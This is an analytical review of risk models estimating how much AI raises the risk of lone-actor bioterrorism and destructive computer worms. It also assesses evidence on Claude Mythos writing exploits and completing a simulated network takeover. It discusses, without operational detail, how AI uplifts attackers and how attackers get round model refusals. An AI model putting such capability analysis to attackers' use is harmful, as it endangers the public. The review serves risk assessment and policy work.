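| Biology PhDs | 150,000 | 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.241% |
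| Science graduates | 20 million | 11% | 26% | 0.06 | 0.686% |
| Others | 200 million | 1% | 26% | 0.02 | 0.208% |
| Total | | | | | 1.1% |

Righetti published 0.15 per cent for the baseline and 1.05 per cent with AI. His figures differ slightly because he used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity to find the spread of the combined result. That spread runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent at the baseline and from 0.15 to about 13 per cent with AI.

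He labels the operational row in his tables as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but uses the numbers as success rates. He also gives three values for people without a doctorate: 26 per cent in the detailed results, 33 per cent in the summary and 50 per cent in the text. The choice of value barely affects the baseline but considerably changes the estimate with AI.

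| Operational success, PhDs / everyone else | Baseline | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% / 26%, as in the detailed results | 0.16% | 1.1% | 7-fold |
| 67% / 33%, as in the summary | 0.17% | 1.4% | 8-fold |
| 67% / 50%, as in the text | 0.20% | 2.0% | 10-fold |
| 33% / 74%, if the label were correct | 0.18% | 2.7% | 15-fold |

A reader who took the label literally would get almost the right baseline, but would attribute most of today's risk to science graduates instead of biology PhDs. AI would then appear to multiply the total by 15 instead of seven. The hypothetical analysts A and B also had matching totals that hid a disagreement about where the risk came from.

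The published death toll also needs correcting. Righetti reports 2,000 "expected deaths" a year at the baseline, but elsewhere he calls this figure the median of his simulations, and his point estimates multiply to about 4,000. An expected value is a mean, and rare catastrophes pull the mean far above the median. If the simulated results follow a lognormal curve (a common shape for skewed data) with his 90 per cent range of 146 to 35,000 deaths, the mean is about 9,000. Righetti values the increase from 2,000 to 14,000 deaths at roughly $100 billion a year and concludes that it meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but by his own assumptions the expected loss would be several times larger.

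### What the AI scenario assumes

Righetti defined the AI scenario by test results, not by any particular system. In a randomised trial, AI would have to enable an additional 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus within three months. It would also have to help them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists scored at 7 out of 9 on average, the satisfactory level in RAND's planning exercise. The Active Site trial found no gain in laboratory work with mid-2025 models, though its tasks were less complete.

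The first test result raises the laboratory success rate among science graduates from 1 to 11 per cent. Using his own judgement, Righetti also doubled the rate for biology PhDs, raised it tenfold for others, and assumed that twice as many people without a doctorate would be willing to try.

Righetti kept the probability of operational success the same, although the scenario includes better attack plans. People who succeed in the laboratory only because of AI would be less exceptional than those who succeed without it, so their chances at the next step should be lower. Righetti assumed that the better plans offset this effect. The argument is sound in principle, but it leaves the scenario's second test result with no visible effect on any number in the model. If the two effects did not cancel out, the total would rise or fall depending on which was stronger.

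AI also changes which group accounts for most of the risk. Biology PhDs account for 74 per cent of it at the baseline and 21 per cent with AI, while science graduates' share rises from 19 to 60 per cent. The baseline shares depend on the assumption that PhDs are ten times as willing as science graduates to attempt an attack. If the two groups were equally willing, the baseline risk would fall to 0.05 per cent, and science graduates would already be its largest source.

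### How ability and willingness interact

No test result supports the doubling of willingness. Without the doubling, the risk with AI would be 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1, and the increase over the baseline would be about fourfold instead of sevenfold. Science graduates would still be the largest source of risk, at about half of the total.

Righetti had reason to expect some rise in willingness, since better odds should attract more attempts, but he did not model this link formally. If willingness rose in proportion to laboratory success in every group, the yearly risk with AI would be 5.3 per cent. Changing only the assumption about this link can therefore move the result from 0.7 to 5.3 per cent, with the same evidence about ability.

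Proportional growth is probably too strong an assumption. Many attackers want attention for a cause or have a particular enemy in mind, and a contagious disease that also threatens their own side would not suit them, however easy it became. Potential attackers would also have to know that AI had improved their chances. One reviewer considered raising the estimate of willingness but decided this would be too speculative. Another expected attempts to increase in every group, perhaps most among science graduates.

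Ability and willingness may also be linked within a group. The model assumes that science graduates who would try are as capable as other science graduates. Research on lone attackers finds that many are incompetent, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate would be too low if capable people are more likely to try because they expect to succeed. Dividing the population into three groups accounts for some of this link, but ability still varies widely within each group.

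### The review by eleven people

Righetti recruited the six experts for their differing published views. He did not know the opinions of the five superforecasters, whom the Forecasting Research Institute recommended based on their answers in the survey by Williams and colleagues. Each reviewer was to spend about five hours on the task in March and April 2025. They read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning, gave a low and a high value for each parameter, saw the estimates those values produced, and then gave a final estimate that could differ from the model's. Afterwards they saw a summary of everyone's answers and could revise their own.

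Individual reviewers disagreed sharply. In several cases one person's 90 per cent range for a parameter lay entirely above another's, so each considered the other's whole range unlikely. Yet the group medians were mostly close to Righetti's values. The median superforecaster's range for science graduates' willingness was about three times as high as his, and both groups gave people without a science degree a lower chance of operational success than he did. Righetti considered these differences small compared with the overall uncertainty.

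This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because people who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay near it, an effect called anchoring. Righetti acknowledges that he accepted this risk to give reviewers detailed information. A median can also look stable when high and low answers balance, and each median here summarises only five or six people's answers. Independent estimates from people who had not seen the draft would have been a stronger test.

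Some reviewers also questioned the model's structure. Both groups' median estimates of the chance of escalation differed between PhDs, science graduates and others, whereas Righetti used one value for everyone. One reviewer thought trained biologists could cause a hundred to a thousand times as much harm as science graduates. Another found that working through the steps compounded errors: "I lose track of what I think as I work through". Although everyone used the same six parameters, structural differences remained because reviewers disagreed about which parameters should depend on the attacker's training.

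### Similar baselines, different multipliers

The medians are less alike when one compares the effect of AI instead of the level of risk.

| Outcome | Righetti, baseline to AI | Increase | Expert medians, baseline to AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make and release a virus | 89,000 to 981,000 | 11-fold | 75,000 to 350,000 | 4.7-fold |
| Yearly epidemic risk | 0.15% to 1.05% | 7-fold | 0.2% to 0.6% | 3-fold |
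| Yearly deaths | 2,000 to 14,000 | 7-fold | 5,000 to 7,000 | 1.4-fold |

The experts' medians for epidemic risk and deaths start higher than Righetti's but end lower. Across all eleven reviewers, the median risk rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and median deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The superforecasters' baselines must therefore have tended to be lower than the experts', even though the superforecasters gave higher values for willingness. They either offset these with lower values elsewhere in the model or gave final estimates that departed from it.

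Anchoring cannot easily explain the smaller multipliers, since it would have pulled the experts towards Righetti's sevenfold increase. But the ratio of two medians may not match any one expert's ratio. Suppose three experts expect deaths to rise from 1,000 to 7,000, from 5,000 to 35,000 and from 6,000 to 6,600. The median rises from 5,000 to 7,000, a factor of 1.4, although two of the three experts expect a sevenfold increase. To learn how much uplift the experts expected, one would have to calculate each expert's ratio and then take the median.

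If the smaller increase in deaths does reflect their views, the objections about training may explain it. Righetti assumed that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, whoever caused it. If epidemics started by people without a biology doctorate instead killed a tenth as many, AI would multiply deaths by 2.7 rather than seven under his other point estimates, because most of the additional attackers would be less skilled. The risk of an epidemic would still rise sevenfold.

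### Direct estimates from a larger survey

Williams and colleagues had asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for a direct estimate of the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. These respondents had not seen Righetti's figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the experts' median as 0.3 per cent. Their median rose to 1.5 per cent when they assumed that AI matched a leading team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and some other assumed capabilities raised it by about as much. The superforecasters' results were similar.

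The experts also estimated the risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus. Their median was 1.25 per cent, but it fell to 0.4 per cent if two kinds of safeguard were in place. Under the first, AI companies would keep their models proprietary and protect them against attempts to bypass their restrictions. Under the second, the law would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. Righetti's 1.05 per cent assumes that nobody responds to the new capability with new safeguards.

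Righetti noted that his baseline of 0.15 per cent was close to the survey's 0.3, a figure he said he had not known when he made his estimate. But the two studies are not independent, because he is an author of both and used the survey's answers as evidence for several parameters. The survey's question also covered epidemics that people cause in any way, including laboratory accidents, while his model covers only deliberate attacks by lone actors. The different death thresholds matter less, because his range for deaths implies that about 95 per cent of the epidemics in his model would also pass the survey's threshold of 100,000.

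The gap is larger for strong AI capabilities. If laboratory success among science graduates rose to 50 per cent and the other values in Righetti's AI scenario stayed the same, his model would give a yearly risk of 3.6 per cent, or 1.9 per cent without the assumed rise in willingness. Both figures exceed the experts' direct estimate of 1.25 per cent for a comparable capability, even though the model leaves out accidents, states and larger groups. The experts may have assigned lower values to willingness or escalation, or expected some defensive response even where the question specified none, but a direct estimate does not show which.

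Later evidence gives another reason for caution about the 1.5 per cent. Most respondents expected AI to match the leading virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. If the experts meant their conditional forecast literally, their estimate of the risk should then have risen about fivefold. Yet the median in the first survey by Parry and colleagues, later that year, was again 0.3 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the later group included different people and answered a slightly different question. The later group may have seen less danger to begin with, or forecasters may react less to a capability once it exists than they predict in advance.

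## AI-enabled computer worms: similar totals, different sources of risk

Direct and modelled estimates also diverge in cybersecurity. A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without further help from its maker. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates how much AI could add to the damage from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of machines. Like Righetti's model of bioterrorism, the study comes from GovAI, but this time the people who supplied estimates did not see the authors' figures first.

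The model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyist hackers to the leading cyber powers. For each class it multiplies three quantities:

expected yearly damage = capability × willingness × damage

Capability is the probability that an attacker in the class could launch such a worm within a year. Willingness is the probability that at least one attacker in the class would do so if able, and damage is the economic cost. Willingness therefore depends partly on the number of actors, which the general formula keeps separate. A class of a million hobbyists almost certainly contains someone willing, while the top class contains only about five states. Halstead and Righetti later thought that a separate parameter for the number of actors might have been better.

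Multiplying capability by willingness gives p, the yearly chance of an attack from one class. The classes are parallel routes to the same harm, so the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅). Multiplying this by the damage gives the expected loss from the year's first major attack. The model leaves out later attacks because the first might prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

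### The case for exploits as the bottleneck

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it gives an attacker extensive control of widely used software without any action by the victim. They split capability into two steps, developing an elite exploit and doing everything else needed to make the worm, and argue that the first is much harder.

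Their main evidence is historical. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms, some of which infected tens of millions of machines. Software companies then improved their security, and major worm attacks became rare. Since 2009 there have been only two, WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017. In April of that year, hackers published advanced exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency. Within about two months, North Korea had used them in WannaCry and Russia in NotPetya.

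Prices also suggest that few professional hackers can write an elite exploit alone. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for one, and their customers include governments. If tens of thousands of professionals could write such code alone, supply would grow and the price would collapse. Halstead and Righetti also examined exploits that defenders had found in real attacks since 2020, and traced none of the elite ones to a hobbyist or a lone professional.

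However, the events of 2017 also suggest that the remaining work is hard. The leak made the exploits available to everyone, yet states launched both major attacks. Many individuals presumably wanted to do the same, but they either lacked the skill or could not finish before most users had installed the updates that fixed the flaws. WannaCry contained many errors even though state hackers wrote it.

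It is also unclear whether the leak mainly raised attackers' capability or their willingness to attack. North Korea and Russia may have lacked elite exploits until then, or they may have had some and preferred to save them for espionage. If they were saving them, the leak raised their willingness more than their capability, because the leaked exploits would soon lose their value anyway. AI that made exploits plentiful could have the same effect, but the formula for the AI scenario changes only capability.

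Some reviewers questioned the model's structure because they thought worms without elite exploits, such as those that alter their own code as they spread, might do comparable harm. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues have since built a prototype AI-driven worm that adapts to its targets. They confined it to an isolated virtual environment, according to Scientific American. Halstead and Righetti leave such worms out of scope. An analyst who included them would have less reason to treat elite exploits as the bottleneck.

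### A small survey in two waves

The Forecasting Research Institute helped survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters responded in July and August 2025, and 4 experts and 13 superforecasters responded again in December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents received a 16-page background summary without the authors' probabilities, which avoided the anchoring that weakened the review of the bioterrorism model. They did not discuss their answers with one another.

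The experts were people the authors could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts. With four experts, the median is the average of the two middle answers, so one person can shift it considerably. The authors also moved some of their own uncertain capability estimates towards the survey results, so agreement between those figures is not independent confirmation.

The table gives the second-wave medians, in per cent, in the order authors / experts / superforecasters.

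| Class of attacker | Rough number | Willing | Can develop elite exploits | Can do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 1 million | 99 / 90 / 99 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Lone professionals | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85 / 85 / 99 | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 |
| Teams of about ten | 100 to 1,000 | 4 / 60 / 90 | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 |
| Mid-ranking cyber states | 10 to 50 | 4 / 57 / 18 | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 |
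| Leading cyber states | 5 | 3 / 35 / 5 | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 |

Everyone agrees that hobbyists are willing but lack the skill, and that the leading states have it. The disputes are about the skill of the actors in between and the willingness of all actors more capable than lone professionals. Estimates also vary within each group in ways the medians don't show. Some experts gave mid-ranking states a 1 to 5 per cent chance of developing elite exploits, while several others put it above 50 per cent.

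### Where the attacks would come from

Halstead and Righetti ran Monte Carlo simulations and found that the three groups' estimates of total damage usually agreed within a factor of ten. That is a lenient standard, because each group's own 90 per cent range spans a factor of ten to a hundred. Multiplying the medians in the table gives a rough version of the baseline and shows how the groups reached similar totals from different estimates for the individual steps.

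| Yearly chance of an attack, baseline | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists and lone professionals | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Teams of about ten | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
| Mid-ranking cyber states | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
| Leading cyber states | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| At least one attack | 4.2% | 38% | 26% |

The experts' total risk estimate is only 1.5 times the superforecasters', but the two groups worry about different attackers. By these figures, the experts attribute about four fifths of the risk to the leading states, while the superforecasters attribute about the same share to mid-ranking states and small teams combined.

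Logarithms show where the difference arises within each class. A positive number means that the experts' value is higher.

| log₁₀(experts / superforecasters) | Willingness | Elite exploits | The rest | Whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of about ten | −0.18 | −1.40 | −1.00 | −2.57 |
| Mid-ranking cyber states | +0.50 | −0.41 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Leading cyber states | +0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.84 |

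The two groups almost agree about mid-ranking states, but only because the experts consider these states more willing and less skilled than the other group does, and the two differences nearly cancel. They disagree mainly about skill for small teams and entirely about willingness for the leading states. The two lowest classes have no entry because the experts' median capability estimate rounds to zero, which has no logarithm.

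The classes are parallel routes to an attack, so their results cannot simply be added. Swapping one kind of estimate at a time shows how each affects the total. Combining the experts' estimates of willingness with the superforecasters' estimates of capability gives a yearly attack probability of 61 per cent, while the opposite combination gives 7 per cent. Averaged over both orders of replacement, as in the Shapley decomposition, the effect of using the experts' estimates of willingness is to multiply the total by 3.6, and the effect of using their estimates of capability is to divide it by 2.4. The experts' total is therefore 1.5 times the superforecasters'.

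The multiplied estimates for small teams are probably too low. The survey asked whether attackers could do the rest if someone handed them an elite exploit, but attackers who can develop one themselves should find the remaining work easier than the average attacker in their class. If everyone who could develop the exploit could also do the rest, the superforecasters' figure for small teams would double to 23 per cent and the experts' would rise twentyfold to 0.6 per cent. The superforecasters' figure would still be almost 40 times the experts'.

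The historical record supports low estimates of the leading states' willingness to release a destructive worm. Halstead and Righetti count only one from such a state in 26 years, NotPetya. If the yearly chance had been 35 per cent throughout, the probability of seeing one attack or none in that time would have been about 1 in 5,000. The experts may expect more wars, or less restraint, than in the past. For small teams, Halstead and Righetti note that some criminal groups probably had the necessary skill between 1998 and 2008, but none is known to have released a worm to cause widespread destruction. That record fits Halstead and Righetti's estimate of 4 per cent better than the superforecasters' 90 per cent, although the two have low confidence in their estimates for all three upper classes.

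### What the AI scenario changes

As in the bioterrorism model, a hypothetical test result defines the AI scenario. In this scenario, a study finds that AI enables 25 per cent of lone professionals to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work, and anyone can download the AI model, which has no safeguards. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both dates now look late because Claude Mythos, a 2026 model from Anthropic, is far better at writing exploits than its predecessors.

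With the authors' figures, raising this probability from 0.1 to 25 per cent increases lone professionals' yearly attack probability 250-fold, to 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85, or 1.7 per cent. The total for all classes rises only from 4.2 to 5.8 per cent. With the experts' figures, the total does not change, because their median estimate for lone professionals' ability to do the rest is zero.

This calculation wrongly combines a probability for a whole class with a share of individuals. The model assumes that all members of a class are equally capable, so its 8 per cent is the chance that the whole class can do the remaining work. The test result implies that a quarter of the 10,000 professionals, or 2,500 people, would have an elite exploit, so the class would certainly contain at least one. Setting that step to 100 per cent gives lone professionals an attack probability of 6.8 per cent and raises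 the total to 10.7 per cent. The increase over the baseline is then 2.5-fold instead of 1.4-fold, even though no one's beliefs about hackers have changed.

Respondents expected the scenario to have wider effects. When asked directly, they thought it would roughly triple the chance of a very damaging attack, and several said it would also imply greater capability among the higher classes. Halstead and Righetti add that AI good enough to write elite exploits would probably help with the rest of the worm. They read the tripling as evidence that exploits are the bottleneck, but it only partly supports that conclusion, because some of the increase may come from help with other steps.

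### A damage range fixed in advance

Halstead and Righetti set the damage parameter themselves instead of asking survey respondents to estimate it, on the grounds that it depends more on economics than on knowledge of cybersecurity. The logarithmic term for damage is therefore zero in every comparison, whatever the respondents believed. If one respondent expects a typical attack to cost $5 billion and another expects $100 billion, the model still gives them the same expected damage as long as they agree about capability and willingness.

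The evidence is consistent with a wide range of damage estimates. Halstead and Righetti put the cost of WannaCry at about $1 billion and that of NotPetya at about $10 billion. Their simple extrapolations to worst-case versions of these attacks range from $6 billion to more than $3 trillion. They considered the highest figures implausible, partly because defenders would respond and costs might not grow in proportion to infections. The insurer Lloyd's estimated costs of $85 billion to $193 billion in its scenarios, and Halstead and Righetti took about $150 billion as a rough upper bound.

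They are less consistent about the lower bound, which is $10 billion in their chapter on damage but $1 billion in their description of the simulations. If damage follows a lognormal curve with the lower and upper bounds as its 90 per cent range, the median attack costs $39 billion with a $10 billion lower bound and $12 billion with a $1 billion one. The choice changes the median loss by a factor of three, twice the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' attack probabilities.

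The reason for not asking is also open to question. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that damage today would depend on how well modern security systems contain a new worm, which is hard to judge without classified knowledge of offensive techniques. Cybersecurity experts might well disagree about how well they would. Some respondents also thought that less skilled attackers were more likely to cause enormous damage by accident, but the model assumes the same damage for every class of attacker.

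### Direct estimates and the historical record

In the first wave, respondents also estimated the risk directly. They gave the probability that at least one worm attack in 2026 would cost $10 billion or more. They also estimated how likely various amounts of total damage were. The researchers used those answers to calculate an expected value, which respondents could then adjust.

| Median direct estimate for 2026 | Baseline | With AI | Increase |
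|---|---|---|---|
| Attack of at least $10 billion, experts | 12% | 41% | 3.5-fold |
| Attack of at least $10 billion, superforecasters | 5% | 15% | 3-fold |
| Total damage, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5-fold |
| Total damage, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3-fold |

Two attacks since 2009 cost about $11 billion combined, an average on the order of $1 billion a year. The direct baseline totals are ten or more times higher, and Halstead and Righetti find them implausible. They argue that smaller attacks missing from the historical figure could not easily fill the gap, because worms spread exponentially and a few very large attacks should account for most of the damage.

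A defender of the direct estimates could reply that if rare disasters dominate the average, a short record will usually miss them and make the average look too low. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1 per cent chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. A 17-year record would have a 98 per cent chance of missing an event that rare, yet the event adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected yearly damage. The paper's own assumptions also exceed the historical average. It puts the past frequency of major attacks at 13 per cent a year and the damage at $10 billion to $150 billion per attack, which gives a yearly cost of $1.3 billion to $20 billion. Both direct totals fall within that range.

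The respondents' other direct answers seem to support Halstead and Righetti. From the probabilities of a $10 billion attack, they derived a median expected damage of $2.4 billion a year for experts and $0.99 billion for superforecasters, close to the historical rate. But they assumed that such an attack would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, which excludes the trillion-dollar disasters to which respondents had given a small probability. Part of the conflict therefore comes from this assumed range.

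The historical record is therefore a weak reason to reject the direct totals, but they have a serious weakness because few people can reliably distinguish a probability of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent. For trillion-dollar damage, that difference changes the expected loss by billions of dollars a year.

The choice of method affects estimates of marginal risk more than estimates of the relative increase. Answers to both direct questions suggest that AI would multiply the risk by about three to five. In the model, AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in damage a year, counting only the first major attack and ignoring any benefit to defenders. The median direct estimates of total damage rise by much more, $52 billion among experts and $23 billion among superforecasters.

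### Policies aimed at one class of attacker

Even when estimates of the total risk agree within a factor of ten, a government choosing a policy needs to know which attackers cause that risk. By the rough baseline figures, a policy that stopped every team of about ten would reduce the superforecasters' estimate of the yearly probability of an attack from 26 to 16 per cent but leave the experts' at 38. Deterring the leading states completely would cut the experts' estimate from 38 to 8.5 per cent and the superforecasters' only from 26 to 22. Halstead and Righetti report that the three sets of estimates disagree even more about the sources of risk in the AI scenario.

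Respondents assessed two policies for AI models that can develop elite exploits. Under the first, companies would keep the models proprietary and train them to refuse harmful requests. Under the second, selected defenders would have four months of unrestricted access to the models before anyone could download them. The median respondent in both groups expected each policy to reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but individuals disagreed widely about how much.

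Respondents thought that refusals would mainly hinder hobbyists and lone professionals, since more sophisticated attackers could get around them or steal the model. The value of refusals therefore depends on whether hobbyists and lone professionals could turn an exploit into a working worm. If they could not, as the experts' medians imply, denying them exploits would prevent few attacks unless the same AI would also have helped them build the worm. The value of giving defenders early access depends less on this dispute, because fixing a flaw protects against every class of attacker, but several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough.

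## Claude Mythos: finding, exploiting and patching software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could write the kind of exploit that the worm study treats as the bottleneck. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company gave it only to selected technology and security firms because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, these firms would use it to fix important software before attackers had a similar model.

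The dispute that followed was partly about which step of an attack matters most. A flaw leads to harm only if an attacker finds it, builds a working exploit and reaches machines that contain it before defenders write a patch and users install it.

### Finding flaws

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, gives the largest numbers. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as severe. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those rated severe. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real and 62.4 per cent to be both real and severe. If the rest are similar, the scan found about 3,900 severe flaws.

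Public records also show a surge. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 severe flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

These counts do not measure how much better Mythos is than earlier models. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, points out that Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an earlier model. Even that comparison overstates the improvement if Mozilla put more effort into the search with Mythos.

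The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, provided the best-known sceptical evidence. They had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos examined the code. Garrity (2026) writes in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, of the five reports Mythos produced, one described a real flaw, one described an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems better than the earlier tools had. Schneier went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calling it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

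The curl result cannot support such a broad claim. If the earlier tools had left only one flaw to find, a far better model would also have found only one. But the result shows that the measured benefit depends on the baseline. Mythos might have found many flaws in curl if the maintainers had not already used AI tools, but it found only one low-severity flaw that those tools had missed.

Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that the practical gain from Mythos was unclear. It saw clearer advantages in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, but later data cast doubt on the severity advantage. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent.

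### Building a working exploit

The evidence of a jump is much stronger for exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some critics had considered the two models equal. Epoch AI found that this was because some testers had used an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, and because several tests had become too easy to separate the models.

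*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two harder, academic-led tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in a browser component. Mythos achieved the highest level of control in 21 cases, and only one other model achieved it, in two cases. ExploitGym uses 898 known flaws, many of which may not allow a full exploit. With some standard protections switched off, Mythos succeeded on 157 within two hours, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Cheng and colleagues name Mythos's ability to write exploits as a main reason for restricting it.

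Both tests supply the flaw, so they measure the probability of exploiting a flaw once it has been found, which is the conditional probability used at this step of a threat chain. However, the flaws in a test may be easier or harder to exploit than those an attacker would find.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes independent tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Mythos solved 73 per cent of expert-level problems, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it in a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a month later a newer version succeeded in six of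 ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing three times in ten would require a 96.3 per cent chance of success at each step, and finishing six times in ten would require 98.4 per cent. In a long chain, a small improvement at every step can double the chance of finishing.

### Reaching targets

The institute gave the model access to the simulated network, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An attacker in such a network can keep trying after a failure. With a 30 per cent chance of success per attempt, five independent attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success, but the chance stays at 30 per cent if the first failure alerts defenders who shut the attacker out. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems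 once it had access, but could not tell from the tests whether Mythos would succeed against strong defences.

Records of real attacks cover this step, but they also reflect all the others. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) analysed data that the security company VulnCheck had collected up to June. The number of published flaws rose by 45 per cent over the previous six months, but the number that attackers were newly known to be using rose by only 10 per cent, to 495. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Since the number of early attacks barely changed, most of that acceleration probably involved flaws public for more than a month.

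Garrity also found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for other flaws. Sceptics can fairly cite this as evidence against the idea that AI-discovered flaws are unusually dangerous. But it is weak evidence of what attackers can do with AI, because the list consists mainly of flaws that researchers found and reported, and an attacker who found a flaw with AI would keep it secret.

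A better sign of secret discoveries is the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day the flaws were published. That share fell from 28.9 per cent in 2025 to 23.4 per cent. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, likewise found that AI mostly assisted existing attack methods in the first half of the year. Neither set of records can include attacks not yet detected.

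### Writing repairs and installing them

Anthropic wrote in May that software security was now limited by how fast flaws could be checked, reported and repaired, rather than how fast they could be found. The counts for open-source projects support this. The May figures for reports and repairs come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the later ones come from Garrity.

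| Open-source flaws | 22 May | Almost five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,500 |
| Repaired | 97 | 202 or 421 |

The last entry has two values because Anthropic's list of individual findings included 202 repairs, while its summary gave a total of 421. Garrity also noticed that the list contained more withdrawn or duplicate reports (247) than repairs, which made him doubt Anthropic's claim that over 91 per cent of its checked findings were real. However, about 2,100 reports were still open, and those settled first may not be typical.

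People have to confirm each flaw, write to the maintainers and agree on a change. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a severe flaw. Companies that own their code can move faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws. AI can therefore speed up repairs considerably, but much of the benefit depends on who controls the software.

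A fix protects users only after they install it. Until then it can help attackers, who can see from the published change where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) studied this delay, called the patch gap, for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. Firefox is one of the better cases because it downloads updates automatically, but they still found a median delay of 19 days between a fix and the release that delivered it. Businesses often take weeks or months to repair a flaw.

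Mythos built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* reports that it finished the first in less than an hour, 18 days before the corrected version was released. The model also succeeded with 8 of 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026) quotes the researchers as writing that the shortage of expertise which used to slow such work "has largely fallen away". SecurityWeek adds that Anthropic's publicly available models also produced some working exploits when the company switched off their safeguards, so restricting Mythos could reduce this danger but not remove it.

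### What each side's case rests on

The case for alarm depends mainly on models writing exploits and people being slow to install patches. It doesn't require models to be much better at finding flaws, because published patches already reveal a steady supply of them to attackers. If most attackers used to lack the expertise to exploit these flaws before people installed the patches, a model that provides it removes that obstacle. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Mythos was dangerous because it had crossed a threshold, even though it roughly fitted the trend after allowing for its larger size. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, urged governments to treat such models as a national security risk.

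Sceptics emphasise that other tools already found many flaws, yet recorded attacks grew far more slowly than disclosures. They also emphasise that an attacker with an exploit must still reach a victim, avoid detection and gain something from the intrusion. Garrity judged the effect by July to be "real but modest", and thought that giving defenders access to advanced models was more likely to help them than to help attackers.

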